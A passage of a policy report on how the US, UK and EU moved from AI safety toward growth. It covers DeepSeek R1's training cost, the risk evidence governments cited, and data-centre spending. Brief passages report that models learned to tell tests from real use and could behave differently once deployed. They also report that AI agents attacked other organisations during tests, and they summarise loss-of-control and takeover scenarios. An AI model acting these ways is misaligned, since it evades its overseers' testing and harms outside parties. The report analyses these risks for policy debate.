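Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, give larger figures for contributions over the election cycle, with $116 million from Andreessen and Horowitz and $50 million from the Brockmans. The money went mainly to Republicans, and not all of it was about AI.

None of this can have caused the turn, because Trump had already revoked Biden's order and published his action plan when the committee launched. But it could have discouraged anyone from reversing course. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said the group had tried to "intimidate" lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety" (quoted from WIRED in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). If she is right, the effect would be hard to measure, because it would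 mostly be bills that nobody introduced.

### Slow growth in Europe, an investment boom in America

Growth is the best-documented motive in Britain. In *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025), Peter Kyle said ministers would use AI to "grow our economy, rebuild our broken public services and improve living standards". Mario Draghi's report had made the economic case in Brussels in September 2024.

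By Draghi's figures, Europe's economic weakness was at least two decades old. A problem that old can explain why a government might want AI-driven growth, but not why it changed course in 2024 or 2025. New mandates explain the timing better. Labour took office in July 2024, the European Commission began a new five-year term that December, and Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. Wanting growth also doesn't require a government to drop safety rules. For months, Labour promised both a growth plan and a bill to regulate frontier AI developers.

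In the United States the economic pressure came from a boom. Investors had poured money into AI companies' shares for 18 months, and in the first week of his second term Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure. Building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, minus the value of imported chips, even if the AI it runs never makes anyone more productive. A president who wants good growth figures and a rising stock market therefore has reason not to restrict the companies doing the building.

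This motive probably grew stronger as spending rose, so it better explains why the administration kept its policy than why it adopted it. By October 2026, some members of Congress were worried about how much depended on AI investment. House progressives introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the bubble burst, HR NEWS reported.

### Rivalry with China

Fear of China also predates the turn, and under Biden it coexisted with safety rules. Biden restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. In October 2023 he tightened those restrictions and ordered American developers to report their safety tests. Trump's advisers argued instead that domestic rules would let China take the lead.

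Sacks made that argument repeatedly. A year into the administration, he warned that too much "pessimism" could make America lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). The rivalry is real, and a burdensome rule that binds only one side could affect the outcome of a close race. How much a particular rule slows anyone is a separate question, and R1 became the main evidence in the debate over it.

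### What $5.6 million paid for

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning DeepSeek trained it to work through a problem in steps before answering. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek released its weights for anyone to download and build on.

The famous price is for training V3, an earlier general model that DeepSeek released in late December 2024 and used as the base for R1. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the computing used to train V3 in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, less powerful versions of the H100s that American companies used.

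| Stage of V3's training | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training, on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of words) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training, including on how to respond to people | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips, so the main stage took about 54 days.

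The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is not what DeepSeek spent. The company said it had left out earlier research and trial runs. The total also excludes R1's own training, but DeepSeek later put that at only $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

The famous figure's largest omission is the cost of the company behind the training run. Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion, though he couldn't confirm them. If the reports are right, the hardware cost nearly 180 times the famous figure. The two numbers are compatible, because the chips serve many projects while the famous figure covers the rental cost of a single run. But starting a company like DeepSeek would take something closer to the larger sum.

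The smaller figure is plausible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that training V3 took 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Meta's comparable Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on better chips, about eleven times V3's reported total, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

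In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that even this saving was normal. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. American models of similar ability were by then up to a year old, so he expected a new one to cost a third or a quarter as much. He also judged V3 somewhat weaker than those models, which he thought accounted for another factor of two. A training cost about eight times lower would therefore be on trend. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3 was between five and six times cheaper, which is within his trend. Outsiders can't check the calculation because he didn't disclose the exact cost, and he runs a competitor. His narrower point, that people were comparing the cost of one training run with whole companies' budgets, holds without his numbers.

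### The market falls and politicians respond

V3 had been out for a month and R1 for a week before investors reacted. On Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's free assistant overtook ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, and Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%. Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, a record for a single day, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) gives a slightly lower figure. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip equipment, lost 7%. Investors feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips. Amodei found the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling", because he expected companies to spend any savings on training better models.

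That evening, Trump told House Republicans in Florida that DeepSeek was "a wake-up call for our industries" but also "very much a positive development", because cheaper methods would save American companies money, The Hill reported. He reminded them that he had revoked Biden's rules the week before. Later, in an exchange published by the Internet Governance Project (2025), he said he did not consider DeepSeek a national security threat.

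Sacks wrote that R1 showed Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO", according to Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*. He said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

The evidence doesn't support Sacks. He said in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* that R1 roughly matched a model OpenAI had released about four months earlier, while Biden's order was in force. The order's reporting requirement began at 10²⁶ operations, about 35 times the estimate for V3, so an American company could have trained a model of V3's size without reporting it. China had also recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*.

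R1 was a better argument against the compute thresholds themselves. Its base model, V3, was trained with less than a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, yet performed close to leading American models. Newsom had warned about relying on model size four months before R1's release, although he was thinking of smaller, specialised models and V3 is a large general one.

The mood in London was relaxed. After interviewing Kyle, the British podcast The News Agents described the government as "excited" by DeepSeek. *How can Labour drive AI innovation in the UK?*, an article from the Labour-linked group Progress, said the new model cast doubt on the need for infrastructure on Stargate's scale. American officials concluded nearly the opposite, but the article's view was more comfortable for Britain, which could never have matched Stargate.

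Brussels fits the story least well, because the EU's official reasons for later delaying its high-risk rules were practical ones, such as late standards.

### Two lessons about chips

R1 also split opinion on export controls. The Conference Board, an American business research group, wrote that DeepSeek "just found a way around" the ban on selling advanced chips to China. Others argued that scarcity had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient, which would mean the controls had failed and perhaps backfired.

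Amodei concluded that the export controls mattered more than before. He argued that when training becomes more efficient, companies use the same money to train smarter models rather than buying fewer chips, so whoever has more chips stays ahead. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and probably happen in 2026 or 2027. He thought smugglers could hide tens of thousands of chips, but not millions. DeepSeek's own chief executive had said that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

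R1 was a poor test of either view. The H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3 were legal to sell to China until October 2023, so the company could have bought them before the ban. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15% and might need another year or two to have a real effect. DeepSeek's success shows that the controls could not keep a Chinese company far from the frontier in early 2025, but it leaves open what effect they would have once American companies had moved to newer and much larger clusters.

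The administration never settled on one lesson. It moved to drop Biden's worldwide chip rule, then asked for tighter controls in its action plan.

### Without R1

Set against the release date, the main steps of the turn look like this:

| Date | Step | Distance from R1's release |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Trump promises to cancel Biden's order | 13 months before |
| July 2024 | Republicans adopt the promise; Kyle commissions the UK plan | 6 months before |
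| September 2024 | Draghi publishes his report; Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | 4 months before |
| 13 January 2025 | Britain publishes the AI Opportunities Action Plan | 1 week before |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Same day |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump orders a policy of AI "dominance" | 3 days after |
| February 2025 | Vance speaks in Paris; the EU drops its liability directive; Britain renames AISI | About 3 weeks after |
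| July 2025 | The White House publishes its action plan | 6 months after |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to delay the high-risk rules | 10 months after |

Everything up to and including the revocation would have happened without R1. Trump's order of 23 January almost certainly would have too, since he signed it four days before the market fell and it doesn't mention DeepSeek. R1's role in the events of February is less clear, but the French summit agenda and the deadlock over the liability directive predated R1, and Kyle gave other reasons for renaming the institute.

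R1 more plausibly affected how hard governments pushed afterwards and which arguments they used. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, predicted that week that it would push Washington to support American AI more. It also gave people who already wanted lighter rules a vivid example. Thierer, who had defended the repeal promise in July 2024, cited R1 in later testimony to the House science committee. R1 also gave American officials a reason to examine Chinese models closely, as CAISI later did with DeepSeek's.

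Another Chinese model could probably have served the same purpose as R1, if less dramatically. Within days of R1's release, Alibaba announced a version of its Qwen model that it said was better. In July 2026, Sacks again argued against regulation, this time using the Chinese model Kimi K3, five weeks after Anthropic proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail safety tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) noted that American regulators cannot directly control the release of a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Regulators could still block the release of an American model, and the White House itself said in its action plan that the American models were the ones at the frontier.

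## Which risk assessments did governments cite, and did they support the policy?

Growth, party politics and rivalry with China explain much of why governments changed course. Whether they were right to do so depends partly on how dangerous advanced AI is, because the danger affects whether safety rules are worth what they cost companies. The main documents setting out the change contain little about that danger, and the three American ones cite no study of its size. Peter Kyle did cite one in his letter of February 2025, but he used it to support continuing safety work. The assessments available at the time gave some support to governments that wanted to avoid heavy rules, but almost none to removing a duty to report.

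### What each document cites

| Document | What it cites on the size of AI risk | What else it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Draghi's report, September 2024 | Its figures on technology law measure burden, not harm | Counts of laws and regulators; a survey of companies |
| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | No source for its main comparison of risks | Matt Clifford's judgement |
| Trump's order 14179, January 2025 | Nothing; the word "risk" does not appear | A claim that earlier policies were "barriers" to innovation |
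| Vance's Paris speech, February 2025 | Nothing | The cost of regulation; a forecast of AI spending |
| Kyle's letter, February 2025 | The International AI Safety Report | An unsourced "clear upward trend" in capabilities relevant to security |
| America's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Nothing, though it warns of new security risks | The race for dominance |
| Digital Omnibus proposal, November 2025 | Its stated grounds are simplification and competitiveness | A forecast saving of €5 billion |

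Executive orders rarely cite research, and Joe Biden's order on AI cited none, but Biden commissioned several studies, including one on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and one on models whose weights anyone can download. In January 2025, the White House ordered a review of Biden's measures. The review covered obstacles to American dominance but not whether any of the measures had made AI safer.

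When JD Vance spoke, the first full International AI Safety Report had been out for less than two weeks. In Roll Call's transcript of the speech, his only figure about AI is an estimate that about $700 billion would be spent on it in 2028. He said the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

The White House had more time and space for evidence in its action plan, which has 30 footnotes. Fourteen of them cite statutes, ten cite presidential orders and memoranda, and two cite memoranda from the budget office. The other four cite Vance's speech, a government tool for speeding up permits, NIST's framework for managing AI risk, and a NIST evaluation of deepfake detectors. The two NIST documents are the closest the plan comes to citing research on risk, and it cites the framework only to have terms removed from it, including misinformation. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from the Georgetown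 University research centre CSET, points out that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation.

The plan also gives no sources for its warnings. The White House wrote that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens", and that frontier models may soon pose new risks to national security. It could have cited existing research for both claims. Without citations, it is hard to tell how large officials thought the danger was, though the omission doesn't show that they were hiding it.

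Clifford was more open about the basis for his advice. In the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), he wrote that no one can be certain what AI will look like in ten years, but that the risks of underinvesting "seem much greater than the risks from the opposite". He gave no source for this comparison, although he footnoted his figures on AI graduates and the share of women in the field. The comparison is also about investment, so a government could accept it and still regulate frontier developers, as Keir Starmer's government was then promising to do. According to Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025), the government pointed out that the plan dealt less with safety than with productivity and growth.

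The evidence in Brussels was mostly about costs. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* places the Omnibus in the context of simplifying rules and strengthening competitiveness. Bonini (2025), in *EU simplification efforts now reach the Artificial Intelligence Act*, reported the Commission's claim that the changes would save businesses €5 billion. A note attached to a copy of the Commission's proposal gives 2029 as the date by which businesses would have saved that much. The figure doesn't subtract the harm to people who lost protection in the meantime, so it can't show whether the public gained.

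Kyle quoted the International AI Safety Report fairly but selectively. He repeated its warning about the models themselves and admitted that nobody yet knew the full extent of that danger, but did not mention how much the experts disagreed. The report lists bias among the ways general-purpose AI can malfunction, and Kyle had just removed bias from the institute's remit. He also gave no source for his claim that capabilities relevant to national security had clearly increased over 18 months, although his own institute had been testing for them.

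### What the International AI Safety Report found

The January 2025 edition was a review of existing research by 96 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The report recommended no policies, so it can only support or undermine the factual claims politicians rely on when deciding whether to regulate.

The experts divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic effects such as lost jobs. Some harms, including scams, fake intimate images and biased decisions, were already well documented, while others were only starting to appear. In one company's tests, for example, judges rated a new model's instructions for making pathogens and toxins above plans written by people with doctorates. It was unclear how much such instructions would help someone in a real laboratory.

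The experts broadly agreed that the AI systems of the time were not capable enough to cause loss of control, but they disagreed about later systems. Some thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others gave it a modest probability but considered it severe enough to deserve attention.

The report called the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Rules made early may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but if governments wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave them no time to prepare. In response, Britain kept gathering evidence and put off the law. Trump ended Biden's main legal means of getting evidence from developers, which is hard to defend whether one worries more about acting too early or waiting too long.

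A second edition followed in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. By then several developers had released models with extra safeguards, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. An AI agent had finished among the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition. Coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

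The second edition also reported that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use. This makes pre-deployment testing less reliable, since a model could behave well when it detects a test and differently after release. Experts still disagreed about loss of control. According to TIME, the United States declined to back this edition, although it had backed the first.

### Four arguments for lighter rules

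Politicians made four arguments for lighter rules, each with its own premises, and often used several in one speech. They seldom claimed outright that AI was safe.

| Argument | What has to be true | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is small | AI adds little to the harm people can already do, and ordinary defences can handle the rest | Trials in which AI lets people do dangerous work they otherwise couldn't; serious harm by AI systems acting on their own |
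| The risk is real but narrow, and belongs to security | The serious dangers come from hostile people and states, and testers find them in time | Serious harm with no hostile user; a danger that testers find but cannot stop |
| Regulation costs more than it saves | A given rule costs more than the harm it prevents | Evidence that the rule is cheap, or that it would have prevented a large harm |
| Restraint at home only helps rivals | The rule noticeably slows domestic companies, rivals face nothing similar, and staying ahead matters more than the danger avoided | Evidence that the rule slows hardly anyone, or that domestic models are themselves a main source of danger |

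The first and last arguments are hard to reconcile, because if AI is powerful enough to determine which country dominates the world, it is probably also powerful enough to do great damage. The White House's action plan mostly avoided this contradiction by combining the last argument with the second, presenting AI as both a prize for America and a weapon in the hands of its enemies.

### Is the risk small?

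The best early evidence in favour of the turn from safety to opportunity came from biology. In January 2024 the American research organisation RAND published an exercise in which small teams role-played terrorists planning a biological attack. Some teams could use the internet and a language model, and the others only the internet. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were.

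OpenAI published a larger trial the same month, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Biologists with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

A sceptic in 2024 could reasonably cite both studies, though they tested models from 2023 and a small trial may miss a real effect. Later models gave more cause for concern. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a small trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using its Claude Opus 4 model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The company released the model with stricter safeguards.

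All three studies measured plans and answers, but making a pathogen also takes manual skill. In the summer of 2025, a group called Active Site tested that skill by giving 153 novices a series of real laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin.

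That trial, published in early 2026, is the strongest evidence so far that a high score on written questions overstates what a beginner can do. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who need less help with technique, and the models it tested were more than a year old by December 2026. It is fair to conclude only that AI had not made novices able to make weapons by mid-2025. The government documents of that year would have been better supported if they had limited themselves to that claim.

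The fullest general argument for staying calm about AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. In their account, researchers first invent a method, then companies build products with it, and then organisations slowly rearrange their work around them. However fast the models improve, this last stage can go only as fast as people and institutions change. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors.

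They conclude that society will have time to adapt and that companies will have commercial reasons to keep control of their AI systems, because an unreliable system is of little use to them. They consider catastrophic misalignment (an AI system pursuing harmful goals of its own) speculative. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse, such as email filters and the screening of DNA orders, than restrict access to powerful models.

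In its own plan, the White House supports part of this, blaming "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations, for holding back AI's benefits. But the essay can't have influenced Trump's order or Vance's speech, which came first. It also supports only some of what Trump and Vance did. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing and restrictions on open models, but they want governments to monitor AI's failures, fund research on its risks and protect whistleblowers.

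Their best-known opponents were Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors, who published the scenario *AI 2027* in the same month. In it, AI systems take over AI research and improve too fast for institutions to keep up. The two groups later wrote a joint article on where they agreed. They still expected very different futures, but both thought transparency, auditing and reporting were worthwhile.

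In August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said those narratives depended on a rapid takeoff in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its competitors behind and quickly becomes a superintelligence. Instead, he saw leading models with similar scores, companies repeatedly overtaking one another, and models developing different specialities. He acknowledged that the models were still improving strongly.

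His observation was broadly right, but his conclusion was premature. Kokotajlo's scenario put the takeoff in 2027, so the state of the market in August 2025 could not refute it. Other dangers can arise without a runaway leader. If ten companies have models that can help with a cyberattack, an attacker can try all ten, and each company has a reason not to be more cautious than its competitors.

The evidence from 2026 supports Sacks's description better than his reassurance. Competition continued, and in July he himself pointed to a strong Chinese model. But capabilities kept rising, and that summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had attacked other organisations during tests. Those attacks are also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Slow adoption gives society time to adapt to products, but these agents did damage before anyone had adopted them. Narayanan and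 Kapoor could reply that ordinary security measures would have prevented the attacks and that nothing catastrophic followed. That reply is partly persuasive, but it depends on companies taking those measures.

### Danger as a matter for security

Kyle and the White House both used the second argument, that the serious risks are matters of security. In his statement to Parliament, Kyle included loss of control among those risks, but the White House never treated it as a danger in its own right.

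Specialists in frontier risk such as Bullock nonetheless welcomed the American version, as did Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a collection of comments on the plan, he wrote that it had been unclear at first whether CAISI would survive under Trump. He hoped the plan's backing would now help CAISI attract talent and work with industry.

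The International AI Safety Report supports much of this argument, because misuse for cyberattacks and biological weapons is among the dangers with the most evidence. But it doesn't support treating those as the only serious dangers. The incidents of 2026 are close to a counterexample, because no hostile user directed the agents that attacked other organisations. A policy aimed only at hostile users would not have addressed that danger. The incidents weaken the American version of the argument more than the British one, since Kyle had kept the models' own behaviour within the institute's remit.

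The argument's second weakness is that finding a danger doesn't remove it, and neither the British institute nor CAISI had the power to stop a release in 2025. Even some people who accepted the security framing thought voluntary measures might not be enough. Janet Egan, also of CNAS, wrote that "mandatory requirements may ultimately be needed" to protect AI companies' models from theft by other states.

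### The cost of rules

A government that says a rule does more harm than good has to estimate both. The closest thing to such an estimate came from the Biden administration. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reported on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers cannot recall these models once people have copied them, and users can remove their safeguards. But open weights also help researchers and small companies that can't train a large model themselves.

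The NTIA used public comments and available research to weigh the benefits of open weights against their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing technology. As Withers notes, the agency found insufficient evidence to show either that restrictions were needed or that they would never be appropriate. It recommended no restrictions for the time being, but advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the balance of risks and benefits changed.

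The NTIA's study supported Trump's preference for open models, yet his action plan does not cite it. The plan left decisions about release to developers and asked the NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt open models. The evaluations assigned to CAISI include some of the monitoring that the NTIA had recommended. But the White House did not say what result would lead it to reconsider openness, although doing so was the most important part of the NTIA's advice if models kept improving.

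Most other versions of the cost argument left out the benefits of regulation. They also didn't distinguish between types of rules, although the cost of documenting a hiring system is no guide to the cost of reporting safety tests on a frontier model. The White House gave some evidence against its own position. It listed "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards", as well as complex regulation, among the reasons that hospitals and other large organisations were slow to adopt AI. If that is right, some rules would speed up adoption.

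Egan added that an accident could harm the industry more than a rule would. She compared AI to nuclear energy, where a few major accidents undid decades of progress, and warned that public acceptance of AI was already fragile. The analogy is loose, because far more people already use AI than ever operated nuclear reactors, and AI would be harder to abandon. But it points to a harm from doing too little that the Commission's €5 billion figure does not include.

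As of December 2026, there is still no good measurement of what the rules cost or what harm they prevent. The EU has postponed most of its high-risk rules, so nobody can observe their effects. Its frontier rules have applied since August 2025, and the large American developers have kept releasing models. This suggests that the frontier rules are bearable, but it doesn't show that they have prevented any harm.

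### Restraint and rivals

The best-supported premise of the argument from rivalry is that other countries won't stop. Withers wrote in July 2025 that Chinese open-weight models were ahead of American ones in capability and use, and he agreed that catching up should be the priority. But Chinese companies also had to follow safety rules.

The premise about speed is much weaker. None of the American documents includes an estimate of how long a safety report or an outside test would delay a developer. Biden's reporting duty applied to few companies and required little from them beyond information, so the delay was probably small. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the benefits of AI depend on decades of adoption, a delay of a few weeks matters even less. It matters more in Kokotajlo's scenario, where a short lead could be decisive, but in that scenario the danger is also far greater than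 the White House admitted.

There is also a problem with who is assumed to be dangerous, because the attacks disclosed in the summer of 2026 came from American companies' models. By the White House's own reasoning, the most dangerous capabilities appear first in the United States, so until rivals catch up, the most important rules are those for American developers.

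## What did governments build and fund under the opportunity agenda?

The day after he revoked Joe Biden's AI order, Donald Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion project, at the White House with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He called it "the largest AI infrastructure project by far in history", according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The money was to come from companies and investors, including OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and Japan's SoftBank. Britain, France and the EU also announced large sums, and most of that money was private too. The governments' own contributions were smaller and less visible.

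### Announced, committed and spent

An announced sum is what someone hopes to invest. It counts as committed once a budget, award or contract backs it, and as spent once a building or machine exists. For Stargate, the last column uses an estimate from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which tracks construction partly through satellite images. Oracle's claim about its funding comes from CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*.

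| Programme | Whose money | Announced | Committed | Spent or built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate (US) | Private | $500 billion | Oracle's contract with OpenAI, which Oracle calls fully funded | About $31 billion at Abilene, Texas |
| Genesis Mission, AI for science (US) | Public | No total in the founding order | Over $320 million in December 2025 | — |
| Public computing (UK) | Public | Twenty times more capacity by 2030 | Up to £2 billion | £225 million for the Isambard-AI supercomputer |
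| AI for Science Strategy (UK) | Public | £137 million | — | — |
| Growth zone in North East England | Private | Up to £30 billion | — | — |
| InvestAI (EU) | About three-quarters private | €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" | — | — |
| AI factories (EU) | Public | €10 billion for 2021–27 | — | €500 million for the JUPITER supercomputer |
| French pledges at the Paris summit | Mostly private | €109 billion | — | — |

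A dash means there is no figure comparable with the others. The rows don't add up to a meaningful total, because they cover different periods and some of the European sums may overlap. "Private" is a loose label for the French pledges, since €30–50 billion was to come from the United Arab Emirates, where the state controls the main investors.

Both European machines in the last column were planned before the turn to AI opportunity. Rishi Sunak's government ordered Isambard-AI in 2023, and the EU chose the German site for JUPITER in 2022. Labour began with cuts, shelving £1.3 billion of computing projects in August 2024, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. In June 2025 it promised up to £750 million for an Edinburgh machine.

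### How a state helps without paying

Electricity is often the scarcest resource for data-centre developers. Cleanview reports that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven between 2022 and 2024, and Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests. A government may help a developer more by shortening the wait than by offering a modest grant, and this help hardly appears in its budget.

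In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for private data centres and power plants. In his last week in office, Biden had ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI, on condition that developers brought clean power. Trump revoked that order but kept the leasing. His own order sped up federal environmental reviews for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts (MW) or cost at least $500 million. It has less effect on the air permits that gas turbines need, because states usually issue those.

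The Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility owned by the US federal government, recently connected Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's SpaceX, to its grid. According to Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, Musk said the connection would supply almost a gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW), but the utility did not confirm this.

Britain combined several of these methods in its AI growth zones, where ministers promise quicker planning decisions and help with grid connections. The first was at Culham in Oxfordshire, where the UK Atomic Energy Authority is based. Data centres in the zones are also due to get discounts on electricity from April 2027. The discount is up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, where wind farms often produce more power than the grid can carry south.

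Governments have also taken on financial risk:

- The US Department of Energy lent $1 billion towards restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose output Microsoft has agreed to buy.
- The American government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, partly in exchange for grants it had already promised.
- Britain offered to be the first customer for British AI chips, with a purchase commitment of up to £100 million.
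- France's public investment bank joined Mistral, Nvidia and an Emirati fund in planning a 1.4 GW campus near Paris.

A government loan costs taxpayers little if the borrower repays it, and a government stake in a company can make money. But if demand for AI is lower than expected, taxpayers bear part of the loss, and headline figures for private investment don't include that risk.

The EU plans to pay a larger share. Its AI factories are public supercomputers with support staff for researchers and start-ups. Its planned gigafactories would each have about 100,000 advanced chips for training very large models. The EU would pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, host countries would at least match that, and private investors would pay the rest, as much as two-thirds.

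### Abilene, from bare land to 824 megawatts

Stargate's first site shows how long the process takes even when it goes well. The company Lancium owns the land, Crusoe built the eight buildings, Oracle leases them and owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI dates the stages as follows, counting only the power available to computing equipment:

| Date | Stage | Working capacity | Estimated cost so far |
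|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Crews begin clearing land | 0 | — |
| 26 September 2025 | Building 1 | 103 MW | $3.9 billion |
| 24 December 2025 | Building 2 | 206 MW | $7.8 billion |
| 23 May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 | 412 MW | $15.6 billion |
| 10 September 2026 | Buildings 5 and 6 | 618 MW | $23.4 billion |
| 1 November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 | 824 MW | $31.2 billion |

The September figure comes from Oracle's statement to investors. The last row is an estimate and may be a little early, since Oracle was still calling the campus "nearly complete" on 20 November. The whole site, including cooling, needs about 1.2 GW.

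Work on the Abilene site began almost eight months before Trump's announcement, so his support can't have started it. The early help that mattered came from Texas and the city. Crusoe applied to the state in August 2024 for a permit to build a 360 MW gas plant on the site and received it six days later, and Abilene gave the project a tax abatement. Even with the abatement, the city expects about $30 million a year in revenue. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that Oracle's representatives promised 1,000 long-term jobs, but that the Texas Tribune estimated that running the campus would take about 100 workers. Rents in the city have risen by nearly 50%.

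The Abilene site accounts for about 6% of Stargate's $500 billion. By April 2026, all six other American sites showed some activity, from cleared land in Ohio to steel framing in Texas, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The seven sites together are supposed to exceed 9 GW by 2029. OpenAI had already dropped a plan to expand Abilene, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site.

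By this standard the public programmes in Europe are small. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, so twenty times its capacity would be roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate of Abilene's current capacity. A European gigafactory would hold about as many chips as two of Abilene's eight buildings. That may be plenty for universities and start-ups, but it won't let either government compete with the frontier developers.

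### What the science programmes have delivered

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy was to link its 17 national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, where AI systems could propose and test hypotheses. The department also had to identify at least 20 scientific challenges and demonstrate a first working capability within 270 days. By the end of December, 24 organisations, most of them technology companies, had signed agreements to take part.

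Those are inputs, and a year is a short time for a scientific programme to produce results. Agreements with suppliers are not evidence of discoveries. Britain's strategy, published four days before Trump's order, is similarly young. The hardware results are firmer. Isambard-AI opened fully to researchers in July 2025, and JUPITER became Europe's first supercomputer to reach a billion billion calculations per second. It will take longer to judge what scientists get out of these machines, and it will be difficult to separate the contribution of AI from that of a faster computer.

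### Who may buy American chips

The American government can also shape where AI capacity gets built by controlling chip exports. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion rule", which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. The rule also covered the weights of some AI models. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but formally removed most of it only on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

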